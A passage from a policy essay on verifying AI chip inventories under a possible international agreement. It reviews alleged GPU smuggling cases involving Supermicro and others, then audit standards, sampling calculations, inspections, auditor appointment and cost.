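The manufacturer's name is not public. Kovar (2026) found in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and a single Dell model. That is a reason to suspect that the manufacturer is Supermicro, though the website doesn't show which servers Lui exported.

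*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Texas case in which Hao Global bought Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad, allegedly mislabeled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The case covers $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported. The supplier's invoice could have been entirely accurate, since the alleged mislabeling came after the sale.

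A seller is among the accused in a Florida case from November 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Janford Realtor, a front company that never handled any real estate, bought GPUs for illegal export. The owner of an Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied some of them, knowing where they were going. According to the indictment, 400 Nvidia A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, with ten HPE supercomputers in one and 50 H200s in the other. The announcement doesn't accuse HPE of anything or say what its records showed.

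The A100s may never have passed through a server maker. If Janford bought them as loose cards, they might not appear in any server maker's books.

### The Thai order that fell through

A case from March 2026 is the best evidence against premise 2. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order that Tommy Shad English placed with a California hardware company in October 2023 for 750 servers, worth about $170 million. He said he was acting for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers held chips that needed a license for export to China, and English signed a certificate stating that they were not going there.

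English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. Before a compliance review, he asked the vendor to add two associates to an email thread. The vendor noticed that one associate's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale was never completed. That April, English tried to buy 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, but that sale was never completed either.

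The vendor kept these servers in its warehouse despite a signed certificate. But the buyers were careless, and a better-prepared front company with a real office in Bangkok might have passed both checks.

The vendor is probably Supermicro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. If so, its staff caught a false buyer in the same year that a much larger one began ordering. Employees allegedly helped the second buyer, which may explain why staff caught only the first. That would be evidence in favor of Supermicro's ordinary checks and against its controls over senior staff.

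### How the cases came to light

| Case | What the seller's papers showed | Alleged destination | What first raised suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia, Singapore | An Aperia company as end user | Malaysia, possibly then elsewhere | An anonymous tip-off |
| Earthmade, California | Permitted end users and destinations | China | Not reported |
| Hao Global, Texas | Probably a sale to a Texas company | China | Not reported |
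| Janford Realtor, Florida | Not disclosed | China | Not disclosed |
| English's order, California | An unfinished sale to a Thai company | China, but nothing shipped | An email in the vendor's compliance review |

For the Thai order, the last column describes the vendor's own suspicion. Prosecutors have not said whether that suspicion started their investigation, and they often withhold such details to protect sources. Still, none of these cases is known to have begun with a financial audit or with someone adding up sales records.

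Several of these cases also involve Supermicro products, or probably do, so they are weaker evidence about other vendors than their number suggests. This may be because smugglers found Supermicro's servers easier to buy, or because investigators looked harder at a company already in trouble. But suspicion extended beyond Supermicro. Nvidia asked both Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a report cited in Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

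Premise 2 is therefore about half right. Any vendor that learns the end user's name from the buyer can end up recording a false one, and buyers allegedly lied to Dell and Asus. There is much less evidence that staff at other server makers help buyers lie. The main sign that insiders at other companies take part is the Nvidia manager charged in Taiwan.

### Listed vendors and private resellers

Dell, HPE and Nvidia are listed in the United States, as Supermicro is. Independent auditors examine their accounts every year, the SEC can punish companies that file false ones, and federal law protects employees who report suspected fraud. Short sellers can also make money by exposing false accounts. Asus is listed in Taiwan and has auditors and a regulator there.

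Earthmade, Janford and Hao Global had much less reason than Supermicro to fear outside scrutiny. A small private company may have to show its accounts to a bank or tax office, but it usually publishes nothing, and nobody can bet against its shares. Hindenburg Research spent three months investigating Supermicro because it could profit if the share price fell. It would have had no such reason to investigate Earthmade.

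This makes a large vendor's records more trustworthy on whether a server existed, when it was sold and who bought it first. It helps less with where the server went afterward. Supermicro had auditors, a whistleblower, a short seller and a board investigation, but none of them publicly identified the Southeast Asian buyer before prosecutors did.

A private reseller's records may show more about where servers went. The manufacturer's invoice for Lui's 27 servers would identify only a company in California. Earthmade's bank statements would be more useful to an inspector, because two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months, and shipping companies don't normally need that many servers. But the inspector would have to get those statements from a company whose owner was allegedly running the scheme.

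Resale can also happen openly. CBS News found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). When a chip is leased, a record can name the right owner while a count of chips by owner's address puts the chip in the wrong place.

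### Other evidence, and who can get it

Premise 3 is false as stated. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of verifying chip exports and give document tracing their lowest mark for effectiveness. They give a high mark to on-site inspections and to two methods that export enforcement doesn't yet use. One is asking an end user to return particular chips at short notice. The other is measuring how long a chip takes to respond to servers in known places, since a chip in Shanghai can't respond to a server in Singapore as fast as a chip near that server can. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, and the timing method provides little information about chips still in a warehouse. Even so, inspectors would have plenty of evidence to compare with an invoice.

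That evidence may be harder to get. Police in Singapore have been investigating several companies, including the cloud company Megaspeed, over servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that the police could not rely on the companies' declarations alone and needed records from other countries. The police asked for information about Supermicro, which they say gave "limited cooperation". They asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and had still received little 16 months later.

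Supermicro disputes this. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had voluntarily given information and engaged with every request from Singapore. The company also said Megaspeed had never been its customer. Even if that is true, Supermicro could still hold useful records, because the police are investigating other buyers too.

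Whoever is right, the police force's request to a company in a friendly country was still unresolved after more than a year. An inspectorate dealing with a rival government could expect more difficulty getting records unless the agreement gave it a right to them.

Premise 4 doesn't depend on premise 3. If better evidence is available, inspectors can use it to correct vendors' records, but the records are still insufficient on their own.

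### When the vendor's government wants a low count

In the American cases, the vendor's government wanted to know where the servers had gone. An agreement that limited the United States' own accelerators could instead give the government a reason to hide domestic sales. Even a vendor with no history of misreporting might then face pressure to record fewer domestic sales than it made, and its regulator might not object.

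Suppose a country is allowed 500,000 accelerators but holds 520,000. Its government could ask a vendor to leave the extra 20,000 out of the vendor's books. At the server prices assumed earlier, the vendor would have to hide $750 million to $1.25 billion of revenue. It would also need another explanation for the customers' payments, and the supplier's records would show deliveries of chips that the vendor never recorded selling.

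It would be easier to record the 20,000 as exports to a country with no limit. Neither the vendor's revenue nor a comparison of chips received with servers delivered would reveal this or any other false destination. Inspectors might detect it by checking the other country's customs records, unless a front company there had filed matching papers.

This is a guess about how states would behave, and there is no known example involving AI chips. But the incentive would apply to every vendor in the country, whether or not its staff had ever booked a sale early. Vendors that depend on government contracts or belong to the state would find it hardest to resist.

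By the same reasoning, inspectors can probably believe an American vendor's books if they raise the American count, because the vendor's government would have preferred a lower one. Books that lower the American count or raise China's need more checking. Foreign suppliers can help with that, since a chip factory in Taiwan has no obvious reason to hide what it shipped to California. This outside check isn't available for a country that makes its own chips from start to finish.

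### The case for using vendors' records

Even Supermicro's records have held up better than its reputation. The company restated nothing after its auditor resigned, and the dollar totals it reported are probably close to right. If so, they set a loose limit on how many accelerators it could have sold.

The records also identify the first buyer, which helps even when that buyer is a front. A US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, but its supplier's invoice would still have given an inspector a name to look into. Asking about the perhaps one thousand companies on a vendor's customer list is far easier than searching a country for unmarked data centers.

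Sales and export records become even more useful once someone is suspicious. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. By the end of June, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents had visited the company with Singaporean officials. In a case against ALX Solutions, a California exporter, the U.S. Department of Justice cites export and business records showing at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from the supposed recipients.

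Even a false record can help prosecutors. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so sending a server to China against American rules is not by itself a crime there, but lying to a supplier can be. The charges against Aperia's executives rest on what they allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus about the end user, so there might have been no case if the suppliers had never asked.

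But this kind of help comes late. Lui's servers left for Malaysia in early 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026. An inspector judging a declaration at the end of 2024 would have had the manufacturer's invoice and no public reason to doubt it.

The cases don't support the broader claim that other vendors' records are as doubtful as Supermicro's. Premise 4 still holds, though, because even an honest vendor with accurate accounts usually knows only what its buyer says about where a server will go. An inspector could reasonably accept Dell's word that it sold 500 servers to a company in Singapore, but would still have to find out whether the servers were there.

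## The audit assurance a treaty would need

An independent inspector would have to go to Singapore and look for those 500 servers, and a treaty would have to define what the inspector checks and may conclude. Accountants already have standards for testing statements that aren't about money, and a treaty could borrow from them.

### What an auditor could conclude

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the main standards for assurance engagements, in which an independent practitioner tests a stated claim against set criteria and reports a conclusion. Its ISAE 3000 covers assurance engagements other than financial audits.

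The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of approving a false claim acceptably low. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, an auditor giving reasonable assurance concludes in the report that the claim is right, while one giving limited assurance reports only whether they noticed anything wrong.

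An auditor can also carry out agreed-upon procedures, a list of checks settled with the client beforehand. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the auditor reports its findings but gives no opinion, so readers draw their own conclusions.

Suppose a vendor states that it delivered 100,000 accelerators to country A by June 30, 2027.

| Type of work | What the auditor could report |
|---|---|
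| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects. |
| Limited assurance | Nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong. |
| Agreed-upon procedures | We picked 299 serial numbers at random from the vendor's list and found 297 of the chips at the listed sites. |

Limited assurance would probably be too weak. An auditor giving it states only that "nothing has come to our attention", which is close to the "no evidence" that Supermicro's Special Committee reported in December 2024. By then, Company-1 had allegedly begun buying servers for diversion to China.

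Agreed-upon procedures could appeal to rival governments, which might never accept an auditor's judgment about a list of chips but could accept its report that it found 297 of 299. The auditor must decline the job if it knows the checks are wrong for the purpose. But it has no duty to look beyond them, and anyone who knows what they are can prepare for them. A treaty would therefore probably need reasonable assurance once a year, with agreed-upon procedures for quick checks in between.

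### A statement to test

An auditor can't test "our records are reliable". It could test something like this:

> As of June 30, 2027, Vendor V had delivered 100,000 accelerators to sites in country A. The attached list gives each one's serial number, model, arrival date, site and end user.

The agreement would also have to supply the criteria:

- An accelerator is any chip of a model that the agreement covers, whether it is in a server or loose in a box.
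- A delivery takes place when the chip reaches a site in country A. Invoices, payment and ownership don't matter.
- A chip that later leaves the site stays on the list, with the date, the new location or method of disposal, and evidence for both.
- The end user is whoever operates the chip, not a company that leases it out.
- The statement is materially wrong if more than 1,000 entries are false, or if it omits more than 1,000 accelerators that belong on it.

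The limit of 1,000 chips is only an example. It is set in chips because a dollar threshold would rise with the vendor's sales. There is a precedent for setting materiality outside financial accounts, as IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) lists requirements for determining it for quantitative sustainability disclosures.

False entries and omissions need separate limits because they can cancel out. A vendor that invented 5,000 deliveries and hid 5,000 others would report the right total. The list also has to cover all deliveries to date, or the vendor could leave out 900 accelerators every year and never reach the limit. If ten vendors supply country A, each could omit just under 1,000, so the agreement would need to set a limit for the country and divide it among the vendors.

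Vendor V could not make this statement from its own invoices, because it often doesn't know who bought a server from a reseller. Distributors and resellers would have to report their sales to Vendor V by serial number.

### Which list to start from

The auditor tests existence by picking entries from the vendor's list and looking for the chips. It tests completeness by picking chips from a list the vendor did not write and looking for them in the vendor's records. Auditors check stock in a stockroom the same way. The standard reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* describes tracing items from the count sheets to the shelves and from the shelves to the count sheets.

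Suppose Vendor V lists 100,000 real accelerators and leaves out another 3,000. An auditor who started from V's list could visit every chip on it and never find a mistake. The auditor could find the missing chips by starting from the chip maker's list of everything it shipped to V. An inspector in a data center could also pick chips from the racks and look them up in V's list, but this reveals omissions only at sites the inspector already knows about.

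The chip maker's list covers the whole world, which makes sampling from it inefficient. If it contains 10 million chips and 1,000 of them appear in no vendor's records, the auditor would need a random sample of about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. A computer can instead compare every serial number on the list with those in the vendors' records, so the auditor can investigate the ones that don't match and use sampling only for checks that require someone to travel.

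Vendor V could make the serial numbers match by falsely listing the 3,000 accelerators as delivered to country B. Only an auditor who looked for the chips in country B would discover that they weren't there. Testing completeness in one country therefore depends on existence tests in the others, and if country B has not joined the agreement, auditors may have no right to carry them out there.

The chip maker's list could be incomplete too. Baker describes how a factory might under-report its output, run undeclared machines or be undeclared itself. He suggests fitting the machines with instruments to measure production. Scher and Thiergart would require key companies in the supply chain to register their production facilities with a central verifier.

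### How many chips to check

Rearranging Baker's formula for random inspections gives the chance that n checks find at least one bad entry when a share f of the entries is bad:

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs 59 checks if 5 percent are bad and 299 if 1 percent are. On a list of 100,000 accelerators, that gives

| Bad entries | Share of the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
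| 5,000 | 5 percent | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 299 |
| 500 | 0.5 percent | 598 |
| 100 | 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad entries and hardly at all on the length of the list. Enforcing a limit of 1,000 accelerators therefore takes fewer checks in a country with 20,000 of them, where 59 checks are enough, than in one with 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the auditor selects entries at random and independently. Smugglers divert whole servers, so chips in the same server are not independent samples, and the auditor would need to pick 299 servers. Opening 38 eight-chip servers would give the auditor more than 299 serial numbers, but only a 32 percent chance of detecting that 1 percent of the servers are missing.

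Honest vendors also make mistakes. If 1 entry in 1,000 contains a typing error, a sample of 299 will include at least one about 26 percent of the time. An auditor could instead sample 473 entries and tolerate one bad entry, which would reduce these false alarms to about 8 percent and still give a 95 percent chance of catching a vendor whose list is 1 percent false.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined the US government's checks on exported goods related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, checks less than 1 percent of exported items a year. That could be enough if BIS chose them at random, but its specialists look for suspicious shipments. Each specialist had a different method, with one searching the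 previous 12 months and another going back five years. Targeting is a sensible way to catch smugglers, but the results can't give an error rate for the shipments nobody checked.

BIS rated 94 of the 676 checks "unverified", which it does when, for example, an officer can't find the company or the end user won't cooperate. A treaty would have to count such items as failing until someone produces them, or refusing entry would become the easiest way to pass. In 111 of 157 checks that the Office of Inspector General reviewed, the bureau's system lacked shipping records or other evidence that a treaty body would need to re-examine the work, and in seven cases staff couldn't find even the trip report.

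### When the auditor can't recognize a bad item

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad item it checks, which replicas are meant to prevent. If 1 percent of the servers have been replaced with replicas, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598 when the auditor spots half the replicas it checks, and to 2,995 when it spots a tenth.

Failed visits hamper searches for hidden clusters even more. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding a covert project within two years. For a project that needs 10^25 arithmetic operations and uses clusters of 2,048 chips, the number is 329 if every visit to a cluster's site finds it, but 1,525 if only half do. The number more than quadruples because such a project may need only one or two sites, so inspectors who miss one have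 few others to find and must go back. With clusters of 16 chips, the number doubles from 24,112 to 48,224. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out roughly 30,000 inspections a year.

Avellar and Grunewald gave export document checks their low rating because a moderately resourced adversary can defeat them alone. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes the related point that end-use certificates are the buyer's own statements and need outside corroboration.

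Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as high, meaning that all three kinds of adversary they considered would find it hard to evade: state-linked buyers with ample money, commercial buyers using shell companies, and brokers who supply banned users. They rate video inspection as medium because someone could stage the scene or replace the live feed with an AI-generated one.

The replicas in the Supermicro case are a reason to doubt the high rating for an ordinary visit. Avellar and Grunewald draw on the indictment for several safeguards:

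- The company names everyone who will meet the inspectors before the visit, and the inspectors check their credentials on arrival. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.
- Inspectors probe the equipment to see whether it works, since the replicas did not.
- They examine labels and serial-number stickers for tampering.
- For stronger proof, they can have a powered-on chip identify itself with the unique cryptographic key inside it.

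Powering on a chip is harder in a warehouse, where the alleged replicas were. The auditor would have to bring a test bench or take some servers away for testing. Another option is a random return request, which gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. The owner would struggle to get a chip running in China to Kuala Lumpur in that time, though embassy staff would still have to recognize a fake.

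Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to be a small burden because operators already replace chips that fail. In a group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, the rate was about 0.45 percent a year. But requesting 299 chips from a country with 100,000 would take out another 0.3 percent, which would increase removals by about two-thirds. It would make more sense to inspect most of the sample on site and request returns only for some of it.

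### Following a chip from the factory to the scrapyard

An annual audit checks where chips are on one date. Several proposals would also track each chip's chain of custody, meaning who is responsible for it from the day it is made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. The scheme might exempt people with only a few chips. The paper treats financial audits as a supplement because companies can forge the documents.

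*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) focuses on the sale and disposal of chips. Under its proposals, sellers would apply for licenses that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Inspectors would also verify the disposal of chips that an owner declares broken or obsolete, so that nobody can resell them. This would close a gap in the draft statement, because an owner could otherwise falsely claim that a missing accelerator had been scrapped.

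*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the last holder in the chain responsible for a diverted chip. This gives an established company a strong reason to check who its buyers are, but would hardly deter a shell company that has no assets and expects to disappear. The previous holder could remain responsible until an auditor has seen the chips at the new site. Sellers would then want to know about the buyer's warehouse before shipping.

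The same proposal argues that random audits of the register would probably be enough because a data center for training frontier models needs so many chips. That is reasonable for large diversions. If 10,000 of a million registered chips are missing, 299 random checks will probably find one. Detecting a diversion of 1,000 chips with the same probability would take 2,995 checks.

### Accredited export auditors

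BIS couldn't carry out many more checks itself. It has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, Erich Grunewald writes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which summarizes a March 2026 proposal by Onni Aarne and Grunewald. Under the proposal, importers of certain goods would have to hire a private auditor. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalize those that failed to carry them out. The auditors would visit sites, inspect a random selection of servers more closely, and report evidence of violations to BIS. Accounting firms could do this work, as could companies that already test and certify products.

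Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often. If auditors chose sites for those 420 visits at random, in proportion to their size, a site would need about 7,100 of the million chips to have a 95 percent chance of a visit. A site with 1,000 chips would have a 34 percent chance. The estimate therefore works best if most chips are in large data centers.

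The three warehouses in Supermicro's August 2025 audit held 2,107 units in total. If these had been real eight-chip servers, they would have contained an average of about 5,600 accelerators per warehouse. On the same assumptions, an auditor would have had about a 91 percent chance of visiting each warehouse, but would then have had to recognize that the units were replicas.

A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) already requires a qualified third-party laboratory to review every shipment of certain advanced computing products before it leaves the United States for China. The laboratory checks the products' technical characteristics rather than where they end up.

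The weak point in Aarne and Grunewald's plan is that the importer hires the auditor. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the importer would have been Company-1, whose executives are accused of helping to organize the diversion. If the accusation is true, they would have looked for the most lenient firm on BIS's list. Accreditation and penalties would limit leniency only if BIS found out about it.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

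A treaty body could choose the auditors itself, so that neither the vendor nor the importer could dismiss one who raised problems. It could keep a panel of accredited firms, assign them to vendors and sites at random, and pay them from a fee on each accelerator.

Some evidence from the clothing industry suggests that an audit's findings depend partly on who employs the auditor. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied audits of factories supplying a global apparel brand and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside auditors, which the study interprets as higher quality. The data come from one brand and concern working conditions, so they are only suggestive for accelerators. They do support giving the treaty body some inspectors of its own, at least to repeat a sample of the private firms' visits.

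Rival states may disagree about whose auditors to admit. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspected country may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or compromise equipment. But the country relying on the result may trust its own inspectors more. Each side could nominate a firm. Both firms would attend every visit, and each could publish its own conclusion.

### Access to customers' sites

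An auditor hired to check Supermicro's records has no automatic right to enter a data center in Malaysia. The vendor would have to include that right in its sales contract, and every reseller would have to include it in theirs. Even then, a host government can refuse the auditor a visa, so states would have to promise entry in the treaty.

The operator would also need an inventory list for the auditor to check. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, US rules don't generally require exporters to keep inventory logs. However, a special class of approved data centers must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. An agreement could apply that rule to every site with more than a few hundred accelerators.

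### Reporting suspicions and resignations

EY raised its doubts about Supermicro with the audit committee three months before investors learned of them. A country could move a large number of accelerators in that time.

A treaty auditor should have to report a serious suspicion to the treaty body within days, without first telling the vendor or its government. If the auditor resigns, it should report this the same day and give more specific reasons than EY's published letter did. It should also have to hand over its working papers so that its successor doesn't have to start again.

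Employees should be able to report as well. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially see some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person. A warehouse worker who could see that Vendor V claimed 800 servers at a site would know if the building was empty. The agreement would have to protect employees who report from retaliation, because Bob Luong's lawsuit against Supermicro has lasted more than two years without a ruling on his accounting claims.

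### If the auditor withdraws

If an auditor can't get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would be inadequate, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, to withdraw. An agreement needs a rule for how to treat the country's declaration after that, because the government that made it may have had nothing to do with the vendor's problem.

Suppose country A declares 100,000 accelerators, 30,000 of them from a vendor whose auditor has just resigned. The treaty body could mark those 30,000 as unconfirmed, without accusing country A of anything, and leave the status of the other 70,000 unchanged. It would send its own inspectors to check a random sample at the customers' sites and compare the vendor's list with the chip maker's. The vendor could not deliver any more accelerators to country A until it had a new auditor. Supermicro took 25 days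 to announce a replacement for EY, and another 14 weeks to file audited accounts.

If an adverse conclusion led to sanctions while an auditor's resignation only caused a delay, a vendor with something to hide would try to make its auditor quit. The treaty should therefore impose the same consequences for accelerators that remain unconfirmed after a fixed period, say 120 days, as for accelerators whose records the auditor found to be wrong. The treaty body would need discretion to extend the period if the auditor had left for an unrelated reason, such as a conflict of interest.

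### Cost

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that their audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly 0.005 percent of the purchase price. That is $2.50 per chip and about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve international travel, specialists and a test bench. But if each visit cost 20 times as much, the program would still cost only 0.1 percent of the price of the hardware.

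Location checks based on response times would add little to the cost of an agreement. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the server network. Tracing old chips that nobody registered when they were sold would more likely be the main expense.

### Confidentiality

A vendor's delivery list would be valuable to its competitors and to foreign intelligence agencies. But the auditor doesn't need to know prices or what a customer's chips are computing. It could see the customers' names and give the treaty body only the totals and the errors.

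Vendors could also keep most of the list secret. Before the auditor chooses its sample, the vendor would hand over a digital fingerprint of each entry, calculated from the entry and a secret random number. The fingerprints don't reveal the entries, but an entry changed afterward would no longer match its fingerprint. The vendor would then reveal only the 299 entries the auditor picks. But the auditor could no longer compare every serial number with the chip maker's list unless the two companies used a more elaborate encrypted comparison.

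Military sites are harder to audit because a state may refuse entry to some of them. An auditor could then give reasonable assurance only about the rest. The agreement could allow each state a fixed number of accelerators at closed sites, but that would mean accepting an unverified number.

### Dependence on clients

Even an auditor that the treaty body appoints may want to please the companies it checks, for example because it sells them tax advice or hopes to. An agreement could forbid the auditor from doing other work for vendors and operators for several years, and require a change of firm at regular intervals. Pressure from governments would be harder to prevent, because a firm with thousands of employees in a country has a lot to lose by accusing its government of cheating. Smaller inspection companies with no other business there might be a safer choice, though they would have fewer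 lawyers if the government threatened them.

EY gave up Supermicro even though it was a fast-growing client, so auditors don't always protect the clients they depend on. But investors would have punished EY for approving false accounts. A treaty auditor would need a similar deterrent, such as losing its accreditation if a second team found chips missing where it had reported them present.

### Matching procedures to the failures

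Not all the problems at Supermicro would have affected a chip count, and several remain allegations.

| What went wrong | Status | Procedure that might have caught it | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro booked sales before delivery, in fiscal 2015 to 2017 | The SEC found this; Supermicro restated its accounts but neither admitted nor denied the findings | Compare the vendor's dates with carriers' and customers' arrival records | The customer agrees to a false date |
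| It shipped incomplete goods | Same SEC settlement | Open a random sample of servers and read the chips' serial numbers | The customer has already added the missing parts |
| Nearly all its chassis came from a firm run by the chief executive's brother, which weakened an outside check | Disclosed by Supermicro; no proof of false records | Use the chip maker's list instead of the chassis maker's | The server contains chips from an unregistered source |
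| Managers did not tell EY about a consulting agreement beforehand | The company's Special Committee found this | Give the auditor direct access to contracts and staff | Nobody puts the agreement in writing |
| Outsiders learned of EY's doubts only after three months | Shown by company filings | Require the auditor to alert the treaty body within days | The auditor waits until it is certain |
| Controls over system access and company-produced lists were weak | Disclosed by Supermicro; BDO gave an adverse opinion on controls | Match every serial number with the chip maker's list | Someone changes the destination and leaves the serial number alone |
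| Motherboards sold to Dubai went on to Iran | Supermicro admitted this in 2006 | Visit the end user after delivery | The goods stay in Dubai until the visit is over |
| Resellers moved Supermicro products to Russia | Hindenburg's analysis of customs records; no known case against Supermicro | Require resale reports by serial number and compare them with customs data | Old or used machines have no resale history |
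| Company-1 was not the real end user | Alleged; Sun pleaded guilty to four counts and Liaw denies the charges | Inspect sites at random and measure chips' response times | The servers never leave their boxes before moving on |
| Replicas replaced missing servers | Alleged | Power on the servers, check their cryptographic keys and request some chips back | Genuine chips return for the visit and leave again |
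| A "friendly" employee audited Company-1 | Alleged | Have the treaty body assign the auditor at random | Company-1 bribes the new auditor |
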